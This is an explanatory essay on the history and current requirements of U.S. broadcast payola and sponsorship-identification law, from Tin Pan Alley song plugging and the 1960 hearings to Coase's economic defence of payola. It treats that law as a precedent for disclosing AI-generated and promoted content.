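# Broadcast payola regulation as a precedent for disclosing AI-generated and promoted content

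## What payola is and how broadcasters came to owe a disclosure

Payola is a payment or other benefit given for airing material without telling the audience about the arrangement. For example, a record promoter gives a disc jockey $50 to play a new single every afternoon for a week, and listeners assume that the disc jockey likes it. According to *The Ghost of Alan Freed* (Repyneck, 2006), the trade paper Variety coined the word in 1938 by joining "pay" to "Victrola", a make of record player. In a related practice called plugola, the person choosing the material promotes something in which he has an undisclosed interest, as when a disc jockey repeatedly recommends a dance hall without telling listeners that he owns part of it.

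Taking money to air a record is legal in the United States if the station discloses the payment on the air. Since 1927 federal law has required broadcasters to announce who paid for or supplied what they broadcast, a duty lawyers call sponsorship identification. Since 1960 it has also required the people who make and supply programmes to report such payments to the station. Kielbowicz and Lawson (2004), in *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*, call the 1927 provision the oldest in American law that deals directly with broadcast advertising. This long record makes sponsorship identification an obvious precedent for anyone now drafting labels for AI-generated media or for paid placement in the software that selects what people see and hear.

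### Song plugging before radio

Paying for exposure is older than broadcasting. In the late nineteenth century, New York's music publishers, known as Tin Pan Alley, made their money from sheet music. The public bought a song only after hearing it many times, so the publishers paid people to perform it. According to a history of the practice in the Washington City Paper, they paid vaudeville singers, whose tours carried a song across the continent, as well as jugglers who needed accompaniment, street organ-grinders, and the men who stocked the player pianos in saloons. Payment might be cash, a suit, some luggage, a crate of liquor or a share of the royalties. A headliner could earn as much from plugging songs as from the theatre. All this was legal, and well enough known that there were popular songs about it.

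The publishers hated the system. In the 1910s and 1920s a large firm might risk $20,000 promoting a single song, and performers sometimes took the money and never sang it. *Payola*, a set of lecture notes by Maloney that draws on a study by the economist Ronald Coase, traces the publishers' joint efforts to stop paying back to the 1890s. An attempt in 1916 led to the Music Publishers Protective Association, which recruited all the big publishers but failed to stop the payments. A trade code of 1933 outlawed plugging, until the courts struck down the New Deal statute behind it. Two years later the Federal Trade Commission considered similar rules but lost interest, partly because ASCAP, the society that collects royalties for composers and publishers, was then facing an antitrust suit. In 1939 the song pluggers formed a union and fined publishers who paid, but by 1944 the pluggers were making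 the payments with their own money.

These pacts kept failing because a bribe was worth most to a publisher when its rivals had stopped bribing. Every pact therefore raised the reward for breaking it, and small firms outside the pact could still offer bribes. Anti-payola treaties usually lasted a matter of weeks, according to the Washington City Paper.

Early in 1929, Variety reported that broadcasters were considering charging publishers openly for plugs, which then cost $5 to $50 a song under the table. Nothing came of it. The bandleaders and singers who chose the songs also collected the fees, and they did not want to give up either role.

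### A label borrowed from the post office

The idea of telling the audience came from postal law, not from any of the publishers' schemes. Congress had long heavily subsidised postage for newspapers and magazines, and by the early 1900s legislators were complaining that the subsidy also paid to deliver advertisements. The Newspaper Publicity Act of 1912 therefore required publishers who used the cheap rate to mark as "advertisement" any paid matter that looked like editorial text. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement a year later as a condition on the privilege of cheap postage. Publishers who broke it risked a fine of $50 to $500, though Maher (1974), in *Purity versus Plugola*, knew of no report of anyone having to pay one.

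Representative Ewin Davis proposed applying the newspaper rule to radio at a House hearing in 1924. *Loveday v. Federal Communications Commission* (1983), a later D.C. Circuit decision on how hard a station must look for the true sponsor of a political advertisement, traces the proposal through Congress. The first draft required stations to announce paid matter "as advertising", much as the newspaper rule did. A 1926 committee report gave the purpose as "to make sure that advertising shall not be hidden from the listener". The wording changed before the provision became section 19 of the Radio Act of 1927, which required a station that received money or any other "valuable consideration" (anything of value given in exchange) for airing something to announce it as "paid for or furnished" by the person or company concerned. Representative Emanuel Celler of New York thought this too weak and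 tried to restore the word "advertising", but the House voted against him.

Hardly anyone debated the change, but it altered what audiences learned. The 1912 label identified a passage as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. From the 1927 announcement, listeners learned who had paid, but they had to work out for themselves that they were hearing an advertisement.

The justification for requiring disclosure carried over from the mail to radio. Publishers got cheap postage and broadcasters got to use the public airwaves, and Congress made disclosure a condition of each benefit. The Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), kept the radio provision almost word for word as section 317.

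For nearly twenty years, regulators had little use for section 317, the rule against hidden sponsors. Advertisers in the 1930s paid for whole programmes and put their names in the titles, so few sponsors were hidden. Kielbowicz and Lawson found only one mention of section 317 in the annual reports of the period, a note that the FCC had handled three complaints in 1939–40.

### Political messages and the Kohler films

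Soap companies wanted credit for the programmes they sponsored, but people with a political message sometimes preferred not to be named. During the Second World War, unions complained that corporate sponsors of radio news were shaping the commentary, and that stations were airing material from business groups as if it were their own. Some stations carried the series *Businessmen Look to the Future* without mentioning that the National Association of Manufacturers, the main lobby for American industry, had supplied it. Listeners to other programmes learned only that a "Citizens Committee" or a "Civic League" was responsible.

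The presidential election of 1944 led the FCC to issue its first detailed rules under section 317. Both parties had sent recorded spots to local stations, and some stations introduced them as "political announcements" without naming the sponsor. Morris Ernst, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union and an officer of New York's Liberal Party, telegraphed the FCC to call the unlabelled Republican spots a "fraud on the public". The rules, issued that December, required stations to name the supplier at the beginning and end of any programme on politics or a controversial issue, even if the supplier had given only a free script or recording. If a station knew that an agent was acting for someone else, it had to name that person or group.

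The FCC set a looser rule for commercial programmes. It had wanted stations to use the words "paid for or furnished" for these too, but gave way when the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade body, and the advertising agencies objected that sponsors already repeated their names throughout a show. Stations only had to mention the sponsor or the product. According to Broadcasting Telecasting's *Payola Proposal Draws Fire* (1960), the original plan would have extended the stricter political standard to all programming, but the industry opposed that too. As a result, stations had to announce a free film about a strike but not the free records they constantly received.

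The only sustained enforcement of section 317 before the payola scandal concerned films about a strike at the Kohler Company, a Wisconsin maker of plumbing fixtures. Kohler had been fighting union organisers since 1933, and in 1958 a Senate committee held hearings on the dispute. The National Association of Manufacturers paid a Washington television station to produce hour-long daily summaries of the testimony and offered them to other stations for $475. When the stations declined, the association gave the films away with a script that credited the Washington station but did not name the association.

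Between 1958 and 1960 the FCC faulted at least 28 stations over these films. It held that a free film was valuable consideration, that news coverage was not exempt, and that controversial material called for "the highest degree of diligence" in finding out who was behind it. It faulted even two North Dakota stations that had picked up the broadcast from another station, which had itself taken it from Minneapolis, because something in the programme should have made them ask. The consequences were slight. The Commission found no wilful violations, and it put a note in each station's file to consider when the licence came up for renewal.

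### How the quiz-show inquiry turned to music

In the meantime, television had taken radio's big shows and sponsors. Stations filled the hours with records, and disc jockeys chose among far more new releases than they could play. By most accounts, everyone in the business knew that record companies were paying disc jockeys, but the FCC did nothing about it. Most of its members disliked regulating programmes, and several were on friendly terms with the companies they licensed. Its chairman, John Doerfer, resigned in March 1960 after his dealings with one of those companies became public.

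Payola came to light in the autumn of 1959 through a House subcommittee's investigation of television quiz shows whose producers had fixed the results. The subcommittee, under Oren Harris, an Arkansas Democrat, had already found one hidden advertisement, in which a department store paid $10,000 to get an employee onto *The $64,000 Question*, where he could mention the store. At the end of October, the subcommittee's counsel received a letter from Burton Lane, president of the American Guild of Authors and Composers, charging that "commercial bribery has become a prime factor" in the choice of music that stations played. Within days the subcommittee closed its quiz-show hearings and announced that it would turn to other kinds of deception in broadcasting.

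The Washington City Paper attributes the sudden interest in payola to a commercial war. Between 1948 and 1955 ASCAP had handled about three-quarters of the number-one hits. Rock and roll songwriters mostly belonged to a rival society that the broadcasters had set up, Broadcast Music Incorporated, and by 1956 ASCAP's share of the hit parade was down to 23 percent. On this account, ASCAP steered the subcommittee towards payola to discredit the new music. The essay is a polemic, but other evidence supports it. Celler, still in Congress, introduced an anti-payola bill in March 1960 modelled on one that ASCAP had suggested, and he told reporters that he thought payola was responsible for rock and roll. John Moss, a representative on the subcommittee, said that "good music did not require the payment of payola", although Tin Pan Alley had used payola too. Whatever ASCAP's motives, the hearings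 found plenty of payments.

The House hearings opened on 8 February 1960 with cases from Cleveland and Boston. *NAB v. FCC*, an essay on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Notice & Comment blog, cites the House report's totals of 57 witnesses and 19 days of testimony over four months. Promoters had paid anything from a few dollars to several hundred for a song, and some disc jockeys had more than doubled their salaries. *The payola scandal heats up* reports that Wesley Hopkins of KYW in Cleveland admitted to taking $12,000 over two years in what he called "listening fees". The phrase suggests that the money bought a hearing for the record but no promise to play it. Members also heard about a disc jockeys' convention in Miami Beach that record companies had paid for. *NAB v. FCC* reports that 335 disc jockeys admitted to taking a total of a little over $263,000, while other accounts give the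 same sum but 255 names, so the average was about $1,000 or less on either count.

Alan Freed, the disc jockey who popularised the term "rock 'n' roll", was one of two men who became the faces of the affair. He lost his job at the New York station WABC in late 1959 when he refused to sign a statement that he had never taken payola. He admitted to accepting gifts after the fact but denied taking money to plug a record. "What they call payola in the disc-jockey business they call lobbying in Washington," he told a New York grand jury. In 1962 he pleaded guilty to commercial bribery and received a $300 fine and a suspended sentence. His career was over, and he died three years later. The offence had nothing to do with section 317. Commercial bribery is an offence against an employer, which an employee commits by taking secret payments, regardless of any effect on listeners.

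Dick Clark, host of *American Bandstand* on ABC television, had a different sort of conflict of interest. He told the subcommittee that he had stakes in 33 music businesses, including publishers, labels, a talent agency and a record-pressing plant. Investigators produced figures showing that he had played songs he had an interest in about twice as often as others, and statisticians for the two sides argued over what the figures meant. Clark replied that he had not consciously favoured his own records. ABC made him give up the holdings, but he faced no harsher penalty, and Harris called him "a fine young man".

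Taste and race probably help to explain the contrast, as the Washington City Paper argues. Freed promoted racially mixed dances and preferred the original black performers to white cover versions, while *American Bandstand* kept an all-white studio audience. Their cases also differed legally, because Freed had accepted things from outsiders while Clark had profited as an owner, which is plugola. Section 317 applied only where somebody else had given the station something of value. The House report on the 1960 amendments acknowledged that ownership interests fell outside the section and left them to the FCC. The FCC tried to write a rule on them in 1961, but broadcasters fiercely opposed it and the effort stalled.

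### Why Congress chose disclosure over a ban

Congress considered banning some payments outright. Harris's subcommittee recommended such a ban along with wider announcements. Celler's bill went further on music. It would have made accepting payment to play a particular record a crime for a station or its staff, with up to a year in prison, if the payer had a financial interest in the record.

The *Communications Act Amendments, 1960* (U.S. Congress, 1960), which became law on 13 September, state their aim as "to require disclosure of payments". They kept the 1927 announcement rule and added a duty, with criminal penalties, for employees and programme-makers to report payments up the chain to the station. The amendments made payola illegal only when the payment is concealed, although popular summaries such as *Radio's Payola Scandal* (Balasubramanian, 2023) say they outlawed the practice itself.

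The hearings partly explain the choice of disclosure over a ban. Section 317 applied to the station, but disc jockeys were picking the records, and one manager after another testified that he had not known what his staff were taking. Requiring staff to report payments to the station addressed that problem directly. A ban would also have been awkward in an industry that depended on selling airtime. Celler himself had to let people buy time on a station and fill it with music, and a bill that allows open purchases and forbids hidden ones is close to a disclosure rule.

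Broadcasters also helped draft the disclosure law. In March 1960 the FCC startled stations by saying that they had to make an announcement even for free records. About 500 official comments followed, and the House Commerce Committee worked with lawyers from the NAB and the three networks to write language that overruled the Commission. Consumer groups had largely dropped out after the first months of outrage. Kielbowicz and Lawson point out that broadcasters even stood to gain from a disclosure rule, because plugs that disc jockeys and producers sold privately competed with the stations' own advertising. By the summer the argument had shifted to penalties. Broadcasting Telecasting's *How Harris' payola strategy hit a snag* (1960) reports that Harris's bill ran into trouble in the Senate because he insisted on licence suspensions and fines.

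### Payment, origin and ranking

A rule can require any of three kinds of disclosure without requiring the others. Payment disclosure tells the audience that someone paid for the content or its placement, and who paid. Origin disclosure tells them how the content was made, for example that AI generated it. Ranking disclosure tells them why an item was selected or placed high for them. For a new record on the radio in 1959, these disclosures would have told listeners who, if anyone, paid to have it played, how the musicians and engineers made it, and why the disc jockey chose it.

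The cases above show that who paid for a broadcast, how it was made and why it was chosen are separate questions. Had the stations named the National Association of Manufacturers, viewers of the Kohler films would have known who was behind them, but not how an editor had cut a day of testimony down to an hour. Clark may well have chosen some songs because he owned a share of them, yet ABC had no outside payer to announce. Payment also doesn't show whether a machine composed a song, since a machine-composed song may air without anyone paying for it, and a record company may pay to promote a song made entirely by people.

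Payola law concerns only payment. The U.S. Code's *Announcement of payment for broadcast*, the current form of Section 317, still requires a station to announce paid matter "as paid for or furnished" by whoever gave the consideration. The station does not have to tell listeners how a recording was made or why it chose that recording over others.

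## What the broadcast disclosure rule requires

Two sections of the Communications Act and one FCC rule govern broadcast disclosure. Section 317 requires the station to announce what someone paid it to air. Section 507 requires people who privately pay or accept money for airing material to report it, so that the station knows what to announce. Rule 73.1212 sets the wording and timing of the announcement. Congress first numbered section 507 as 508, and the U.S. Code still prints it as 47 U.S.C. 508, so writers on payola use both numbers. In these sections, "radio station" includes television stations.

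### What counts as payment

*Title 47* of the U.S. Code requires a station to make an announcement when it accepts "money, service or other valuable consideration", directly or indirectly, for broadcasting something. A promise of payment also counts, so a station that agrees in March to play a record for money it will collect in June must make the announcement from the first play. There is no minimum sum, so even $5 in cash triggers the duty.

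Goods and services also count as payment. An announcer who gets a Cadillac for his own use in return for mentioning the donor's product has taken payment, according to an official example printed in Broadcasting Telecasting (1960). A station also takes payment when it gives a band extra airplay for performing free at its summer festival, a practice known as showola. The FCC's *Covert Manipulation of Radio Airplay Based on Artist Participation in Promotions* (2025) warned stations about such deals, and the FCC (2026) later settled an investigation of them with iHeartMedia, the largest owner of American radio stations. Artists may still perform for free, but secretly trading the performance for airplay violates the rule.

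Both sections cover payment for putting something on the air. Their wording doesn't cover a payment to keep a rival's record off the air, although that might still be commercial bribery, the offence to which Alan Freed pleaded guilty.

### Free records and the grand piano

Stations receive many useful things for free, including records, books to review and furniture for a set. Broadcasting Telecasting reported that within days of the FCC's March 1960 notice on free records, many stations had either stopped playing them or begun telling listeners that the manufacturers had supplied them. Kielbowicz and Lawson report that five commissioners at the broadcasters' convention that April gave four different interpretations of their own notice.

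Congress responded with an exemption under which services or property that a station gets free, or at a nominal charge, for use on or in connection with a broadcast do not count as consideration. The station loses the exemption if the supplier provided them in return for an on-air identification that goes beyond what is "reasonably related" to their use. The exemption does not cover money. A manufacturer can lend a refrigerator for a kitchen scene without any announcement, but if it also pays the producer $50 to put it there, the station must announce the payment.

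A label can give a station the copies of a record it needs for broadcasting without a disclosure. Extra copies count as payment, since the station can use them for other purposes, such as door prizes at its dances. The disc jockey can also introduce a free record as the latest release by "a new singing sensation" without a disclosure, if he normally talks that way and has received nothing else.

The House Commerce Committee explained the exemption through 27 examples, which industry representatives drafted with the committee and the FCC's staff. The FCC adopted all of them in a 1963 notice and added nine more. Rule 73.1212 still refers stations to that notice, as modified in 1975, so these examples remain the official guide to what the exemption covers.

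In one example, which Broadcasting Telecasting also printed, a manufacturer lends a grand piano for a televised concert. The station need not announce anything if the maker's name appears on the piano at its normal size and viewers see it when the camera moves in on the pianist's hands. The station must make an announcement if the manufacturer insists on covering the normal name with a larger one that appears on screen, or if the camera focuses unduly on the normal name instead of the pianist's hands.

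Whether a free refrigerator requires an announcement depends on how the programme presents it. In a drama, the line "Donald, go get the meat from my new X refrigerator" requires one if the manufacturer supplied the appliance on the understanding that someone would name the brand. On a giveaway show, the host can name the brand and describe the refrigerator's capacity without an announcement, because viewers want to know how good the prize is. He can't tell the women watching to buy one without an announcement. The committee compared each case with what a broadcaster would have said about a refrigerator it had bought itself. It reasoned that the broadcaster would have described the prize but would not have promoted it for free.

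Whether a station must make an announcement therefore depends on how much the supplier gave and how much promotion it got. Kielbowicz and Lawson conclude that the station must make one when both are high and need not when both are low, while mixed cases need a closer look. An increase in either can make an announcement necessary. For example, a manufacturer can lend a car for a detective to drive in a mystery without an announcement, even if viewers can recognise the model. But the station must make an announcement if the producer keeps the car for himself, or if the manufacturer lent it in return for having the villain praise "that speedy Chrysler".

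The test is sensible but generous to the industry. Broadcasters drafted two of the examples the FCC added. Under one of them, a manufacturer may lend a production company cars to drive its cast and executives around, as long as nobody uses them privately. The test also depends on custom, so if hosts in some type of programme start routinely praising brands, it becomes easier to argue that a particular mention is reasonably related to the show.

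### Reporting up the chain

Because a station can't announce a payment it doesn't know about, the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of payments to individuals connected with broadcasts*, the current text of section 507, requires payments to be reported before the broadcast. When someone pays a station's employee to air something, both the payer and the employee must tell the station. People who pay or take money while a programme is in production have the same duty, but they can report to the payee's employer or to whoever commissioned the programme. Anyone who supplies a programme must disclose what they know about payments for including material in it.

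Suppose a soft-drink company pays a comedy writer to put its brand into a sketch. Both must tell the production company about the payment, and the production company must tell the syndicator, a firm that sells the same show to many stations. The syndicator must tell every station that buys the show. Each station must then make the announcement it would have had to make if it had taken the money itself. If the production company includes the announcement in the programme, the law accepts that in place of a report.

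Such payments were common in television. At FCC hearings in Los Angeles in 1960 and 1961, agents described how they planted products in shows through friendly writers, directors and producers. Whoever got a product into a show might receive a gift certificate or a case of whiskey. Agents rarely paid cash, and when they did, the average was $100.

The chain depends on the people at its beginning, because suppliers must pass on what they know but have no duty to ask questions. In 2003, for example, the clothing company 205 Flava said it had paid the winner of *American Idol* at least $10,000 to wear its jerseys on the air. He reportedly kept the deal from the producers, who had banned such arrangements because they conflicted with the show's sponsors. The producers therefore had nothing to pass on to the network.

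### How hard a station must look

The U.S. Code requires a station to use "reasonable diligence" to find out from its employees, and from the other people it deals with directly, about any payments. A station that buys a show from a syndicator must ask the syndicator about payments, but it need not track down the writer.

The statute does not define how much asking is enough. In its 2025 advisory, the FCC wrote that this depends on how exposed a station is to payola. It expects more from a station whose playlist counts towards the record charts than from an all-news station. It also warned that a chart-reporting station may fall short if it merely has employees sign affidavits promising to obey the law. The advisory does not list the steps that would satisfy the duty.

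The FCC has been much more specific about foreign governments. Since 2021 it has required special announcements when a foreign government or its agent provides a programme for leased airtime. At first the station had to ask the lessee about any such link, check the answer against two government sources and keep a record. After an appeals court struck down the checking step in 2022, the FCC wrote a new version. Stations must now obtain either a certification on an FCC template or a set of screenshots, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Further Delays But Only In Part Broadcasters Obligations*.

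The new procedure has applied to new and renewed leases since 7 June 2026. The FCC (2026) suspended the procedure for advertisements and paid public service announcements for up to two years while it weighs the costs, noting that its record contained no evidence of such advertisements from foreign governments. A station that actually knows a foreign government provided an advertisement must still announce that. A fixed procedure like this is easier to follow and check than "reasonable diligence", but a station could complete every step and still miss a sponsor that lies.

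### What listeners hear

Rule 73.1212, the FCC's *Sponsorship identification; list retention; related requirements* (2021), requires the station to announce at the time of the broadcast that the material is "sponsored, paid for, or furnished", wholly or in part, and who provided the consideration or on whose behalf they provided it. A notice on the station's website or a credit at the end of the month would not meet the rule.

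The announcement must give the payer's true identity. Record companies often work through independent promoters. When a promoter arranges a deal for a label, the station must name the label instead of the promoter if it knows whom the promoter represents or could find out with reasonable diligence.

An ordinary advertisement still needs to name the company or its product only once, if that makes clear who the sponsor is. A soap commercial that names the soap therefore needs no further announcement. But naming a paid record would hardly tell listeners that it was sponsored, because disc jockeys name the song and the singer whether or not anyone has paid.

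The station does not have to announce the price, the number of plays or any other terms of the deal. "This record was paid for by Acme Records" would satisfy the rule whether the label paid $50 or $50,000. Listeners learn that the label paid, but not whether it paid enough to explain why they keep hearing the song.

### Politics and controversy

The stricter 1944 rule for programmes on politics and controversial issues still applies despite the exemption for free material. A station must name whoever supplied a free film, script or speaker to get such a programme on the air, but one announcement is enough if the programme lasts five minutes or less.

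When the supplier or payer is an organisation, the station must also keep a list of its chief officers or directors for two years and let the public inspect it. Viewers learn little from a name such as "Citizens for Better Roads", but they may learn from the list that its directors all work for paving companies. For televised advertisements about candidates, the sponsor's name must fill at least 4 percent of the picture's height and stay on screen for at least four seconds.

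The FCC applied the stricter standard even to very short items. In 1960 the National Council of Churches asked to omit the announcement from 60- and 90-second film clips from its convention because it didn't want to lose any of that time. The FCC refused because the clips might touch on controversial issues, and suggested showing the announcement as text over the picture.

### Waivers

Congress let the FCC waive the announcement where the public interest does not require it. A waiver also removes the duty to report payments up the production chain. One standing waiver covers classified advertisements by individuals, such as a listener selling a used lawnmower, but not those by businesses. The station must instead keep a list of the individual advertisers' names and addresses for two years and show it to anyone with a legitimate interest.

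Another exception covers films made mainly for cinemas. In 1961 the FCC proposed to presume that every new film would eventually appear on television, which would have brought paid product placements in films under the rule. The studios replied that no company would pay for a television showing years away, when the product might no longer be on sale. The FCC gave way, so a station can show a Hollywood film without announcing that a car company paid the studio to feature its cars. If the car company pays the station to show the film, the station must still announce that payment.

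### A $500 deal, step by step

Suppose a record label pays a disc jockey $500 to play a new single twenty times. The payment is money, so the exemption for free records doesn't apply.

Before the first play, the label and the disc jockey must each tell the station about the deal. The duty begins when they make the agreement, even if the label has not yet paid. The station can then refuse to air the record under those terms, and it has nothing to announce. If it goes ahead, it must tell listeners each of the twenty times that the label paid for the play. Everyone has then obeyed these sections, although the disc jockey may still have broken his employer's own rules.

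A label or disc jockey that does not disclose the payment commits a crime, punishable for each violation by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The wording does not make clear whether a single deal for twenty plays would count as one violation or twenty. According to the FCC's public guidance, the Department of Justice handles criminal cases. The FCC can fine the station or impose other administrative sanctions. Coats (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* that, since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, a company that refuses to pay an FCC fine can insist on a jury trial before the government collects.

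| Who stays silent | Label | Disc jockey | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No offence | No offence | No breach |
| Label only | Crime | No offence | Must announce, because the disc jockey reported the deal |
| Disc jockey only | No offence | Crime | Must announce, because the label reported the deal |
| Label and disc jockey | Crime | Crime | In breach if it did not use reasonable diligence |
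| Station only | No offence | No offence | In breach for failing to announce |

The hardest case for a station is when the label and the disc jockey both hide the deal. Under the statute's wording, a station that made a proper effort and found nothing has done its duty. In its 2025 advisory, the FCC acknowledges that stations are often victims of payola. But the law firm Pillsbury warns broadcasters that an employee's violation usually puts the employer in breach too, so a manager would be unwise to rely on not having known.

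If the label had paid the $500 to the station instead, nobody would have had to report the payment, because the station would already have known about it. The payment would have been lawful as long as the station made the twenty announcements. If the disc jockey had hosted a syndicated show on a hundred stations, all hundred would have had to make the announcements.

### When the owner is the one who benefits

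Section 317 does not apply when a station plays a single because it owns the record label, just as it did not apply to Dick Clark's holdings. The FCC's failed proposal of May 1961 would have required an announcement whenever a broadcast promoted a product or service in which the station or network had a financial interest. It would also have covered the interests of their officers, employees and on-air performers, and of anyone who owned at least 10 percent of the business.

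The FCC attached 13 examples. A network that owned a record company could name the label on the air without disclosure, since announcers normally did so, but unusual praise for the record would require disclosure. Station employees with a stake in a band could let it perform without an announcement unless the audience also heard where the band was playing next.

Broadcasters ridiculed the plan. One law firm asked whether a station that showed the comedian Shelley Berman doing one of his well-known telephone routines would have to announce that its janitor had put his life savings into 50 shares of the telephone company AT&T. The serious objection was that stations would have had to track the changing investments of everyone who worked for them and check every enthusiastic remark against the list.

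Narrower versions could have met much of that objection. Broadcasters themselves suggested covering only substantial interests, or only employees who had influenced the broadcast in question. Either version would have exempted the janitor, but probably not Clark.

The proposal failed mainly for political reasons. The FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, was also trying to limit the amount of advertising on the air, and the industry persuaded Congress to rebuke the Commission for it. He left in 1963 and his reforms stalled. The own-interest proposal remained pending. In a tentative order of May 1970, which Maher quotes, the FCC said that stations should present material "on the basis of its own merit, appeal, popularity, or significance", and that the audience should know when an outside financial interest might have influenced the choice.

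That principle comes closer to ranking disclosure than anything in section 317, because it concerns the station's reasons for choosing the material and does not depend on a payment. Rule 73.1212 contains no general duty of this kind, but Pillsbury advises stations to watch for plugola among their staff.

### Where the rule stops

Sections 317 and 507 apply to material for broadcast by a radio or television station. A separate FCC rule, 76.1615, extends sponsorship identification to cable, but only to programming that the cable operator originates. Neither the statute nor these rules cover streaming services, podcasts or social media. If the label in the example paid the $500 to the editor of a popular playlist on a streaming service instead, section 507 would not require either of them to report the payment, and section 317 would not require the service to announce it to listeners.

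## Why gatekeepers sell exposure

Few people seek out a song they have never heard, so a record label has a reason to pay a gatekeeper, someone who decides which of many works reach an audience. That could be a disc jockey in 1959 or a playlist editor today. Stations, platforms and record charts can be gatekeepers too.

Gatekeepers have far more candidates than places. Repyneck reports that in the 1980s a Top 40 station might receive 50 or more new singles a week and have room for three or four. Each place was worth money to the labels, but the station usually didn't charge for it. When something valuable has no price, the obvious way to compete for it is to pay whoever hands it out.

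Some stations set a price for airplay. According to Time's *Block That Schlock*, the Detroit station WKMH sold an "Album of the Week" deal in the 1950s for $350 a week, for at least six weeks. The station played the record 114 times a week, with a commercial before and after each play, so a label paid about $3 a play. Elsewhere the price was secret, but Performing Songwriter's *Alan Freed and the Radio Payola Scandal* puts the typical payment to a disc jockey at $50 a week per record.

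### The record business in the 1950s

Variety (1961) put the price of a single at 98 cents, against $3.98 for an album. If a label cleared 25 cents on each single, 200 extra sales would cover a $50 payment. But one record executive told Time that it cost $22,000 to make a record popular in Chicago, because the singer, the manager, the station and the disc jockeys all expected money. At 25 cents a copy, the label would need 88,000 extra sales to recover that. It could hardly count on so many in Chicago alone, but a hit there might spread to other cities.

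There were also more people to persuade, as Performing Songwriter reports that the number of disc jockeys grew from 250 to over 5,000. Joe Finan, a Cleveland disc jockey, told the House subcommittee that most stations received so many records that listening to all of them was impractical. According to EBSCO's summary of his testimony, several companies therefore paid disc jockeys just to listen to their records.

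In March 1960 Broadcasting Telecasting described a new company, Record Promotion Inc., that promoted records without paying disc jockeys. Its founder called it "the answer" to payola. The company charged labels, publishers and artists $50 per record per area. Its salesmen would visit disc jockeys, try to talk them into playing the record, and report what the disc jockeys and the public thought of it. The founder had opened offices in five areas and hoped to add 15 more, which would have brought the cost of covering all of them to $1,000 a record.

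Meanwhile the largest record companies were having fewer hits. According to Maloney, Capitol, Columbia, Decca and RCA Victor together had 78 percent of Billboard's top ten hits from 1948 to 1955, 66 percent in 1956, 40 percent in 1957 and 34 percent in 1959. Small independent labels selling rock and roll, rhythm and blues and country took much of the share they lost.

ASCAP was losing ground to Broadcast Music Incorporated (BMI) at the same time. By the middle of the decade, according to Performing Songwriter, BMI had almost two new singles for every one of ASCAP's. Both societies collected royalties when stations played their members' songs, so airplay earned money whether or not it sold records. A law that made rock and roll harder to promote could have won some of that income back for ASCAP's members. ASCAP blamed BMI for payola. Billboard also wanted reform but wrote that payola "cannot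 be pinned on rock 'n' roll".

### Coase's defence of payola

The economist Ronald Coase, who later won a Nobel prize, used this history to defend payola. *Payola in Radio and Television Broadcasting* (Coase, 1979) starts from the observation that a station advertises a record every time it plays a song. Airtime is limited, so somebody has to decide which records get this advertising. As Sidak and Kronemyer summarise the argument in *The “New Payola” and the American Record Industry*, payola puts a price on airtime and allocates it to the labels that value it most.

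Those labels are likely to have good records. A label has a limited promotion budget and gains most by spending it on records that people will buy once they have heard them.

Disc jockeys who play bad records for money see their ratings fall and may lose their jobs. Maloney adds that they would also lose future payola, since labels pay the most to disc jockeys with the most listeners. Disc jockeys will therefore take money mainly for unknown records that might catch on.

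A disc jockey's employer may not lose by payola either. Oxford University Press' *Under the influence of rock'n'roll* (2015) explains that station owners often approved of payola because it drew more people to the job and so lowered salaries. A disc jockey who wants $10,000 a year and expects $3,000 in payola will accept a salary of $7,000. The owner then benefits from the labels' $3,000 without selling anything.

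Coase also argued that banning payola helps established companies. A newcomer that lacks their famous singers and large distribution networks may have only a good record and some cash, so a ban takes away one of its few ways into the market. According to Coase, established firms had used campaigns against payola since the 1890s to cut their own advertising costs and keep newcomers out. Wright (2006), in *Why Spitzer's Payola Attacks Will Harm Consumers*, applies this argument to a later investigation by New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer. The music companies had never managed to enforce their own agreements to stop paying, and now the state would do it for them. Wright notes that most of them seemed happy to cooperate.

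Coase argued that without payola, stations would choose the records that brought in the most advertising rather than the best ones. He warned that banning payola "may result in worse record programs".

Independent record companies gained ground on the charts in the 1950s while payola was common, which fits this account. But payola was much older than that, and the four big companies still had 78 percent of the hits in the early 1950s. They lost more than half of that share within four years, so something besides payola must have changed. Teenagers' enthusiasm for rock and roll is an obvious candidate.

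### A station with two open slots

A small model helps show when Coase's argument works. A station has K open slots. For each record, it estimates an audience value, a, the advertising revenue it will earn because listeners like the record and stay tuned. The label offers a payment, p. The station plays the K records with the highest a + p. One record displaces another when its extra payment is larger than the audience value the station gives up.

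Suppose K is 2 and the station has four new records that nobody there has had time to hear. It estimates the audience value of each at $30. The labels have watched crowds react to the songs, so they know more, and they offer more for the records they expect to sell.

| Record | Station's estimate | Payment | Sum | True audience value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | $24 | $54 | $60 |
| B | $30 | $20 | $50 | $50 |
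| C | $30 | $8 | $38 | $20 |
| D | $30 | $4 | $34 | $10 |

The station plays A and B, which listeners like best, for a total audience value of $110. Without payments, it would have to pick at random, for an average of $70. An article quoted in Crooked Timber's *Department of You Couldn't Make This Up* (2005) defends payola on these grounds, arguing that labels' offers help a station learn which gangsta rap tracks are any good.

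Now suppose the station has heard all four records and judges them correctly. B is a small label's 98-cent single, which few shops stock. C comes from a large company that hopes to sell a $3.98 album in every shop in town, so each listener won over is worth more to that company than to B's label.

| Record | Audience value | Payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 | $5 | $65 |
| B | $50 | $5 | $55 |
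| C | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| D | $10 | $30 | $40 |

This time the station plays A and C. C's payment is $35 higher than B's, which more than makes up for the drop in audience value from $110 to $80. With $45 in total payments, the station ends up with $125. The threat of lower ratings did restrain the station, as Coase said it would, but C's label offered enough to outweigh it.

So payments help listeners when labels know something the station doesn't and when the records people like are also the ones that gain most from airplay. The second condition can easily fail. Maloney, who mostly agrees with Coase, points out that Elvis Presley's "Love Me Tender" may have needed no plugging in 1956 because everyone knew it would be a hit. A disc jockey who played only the records that labels paid the most to promote might have left it out.

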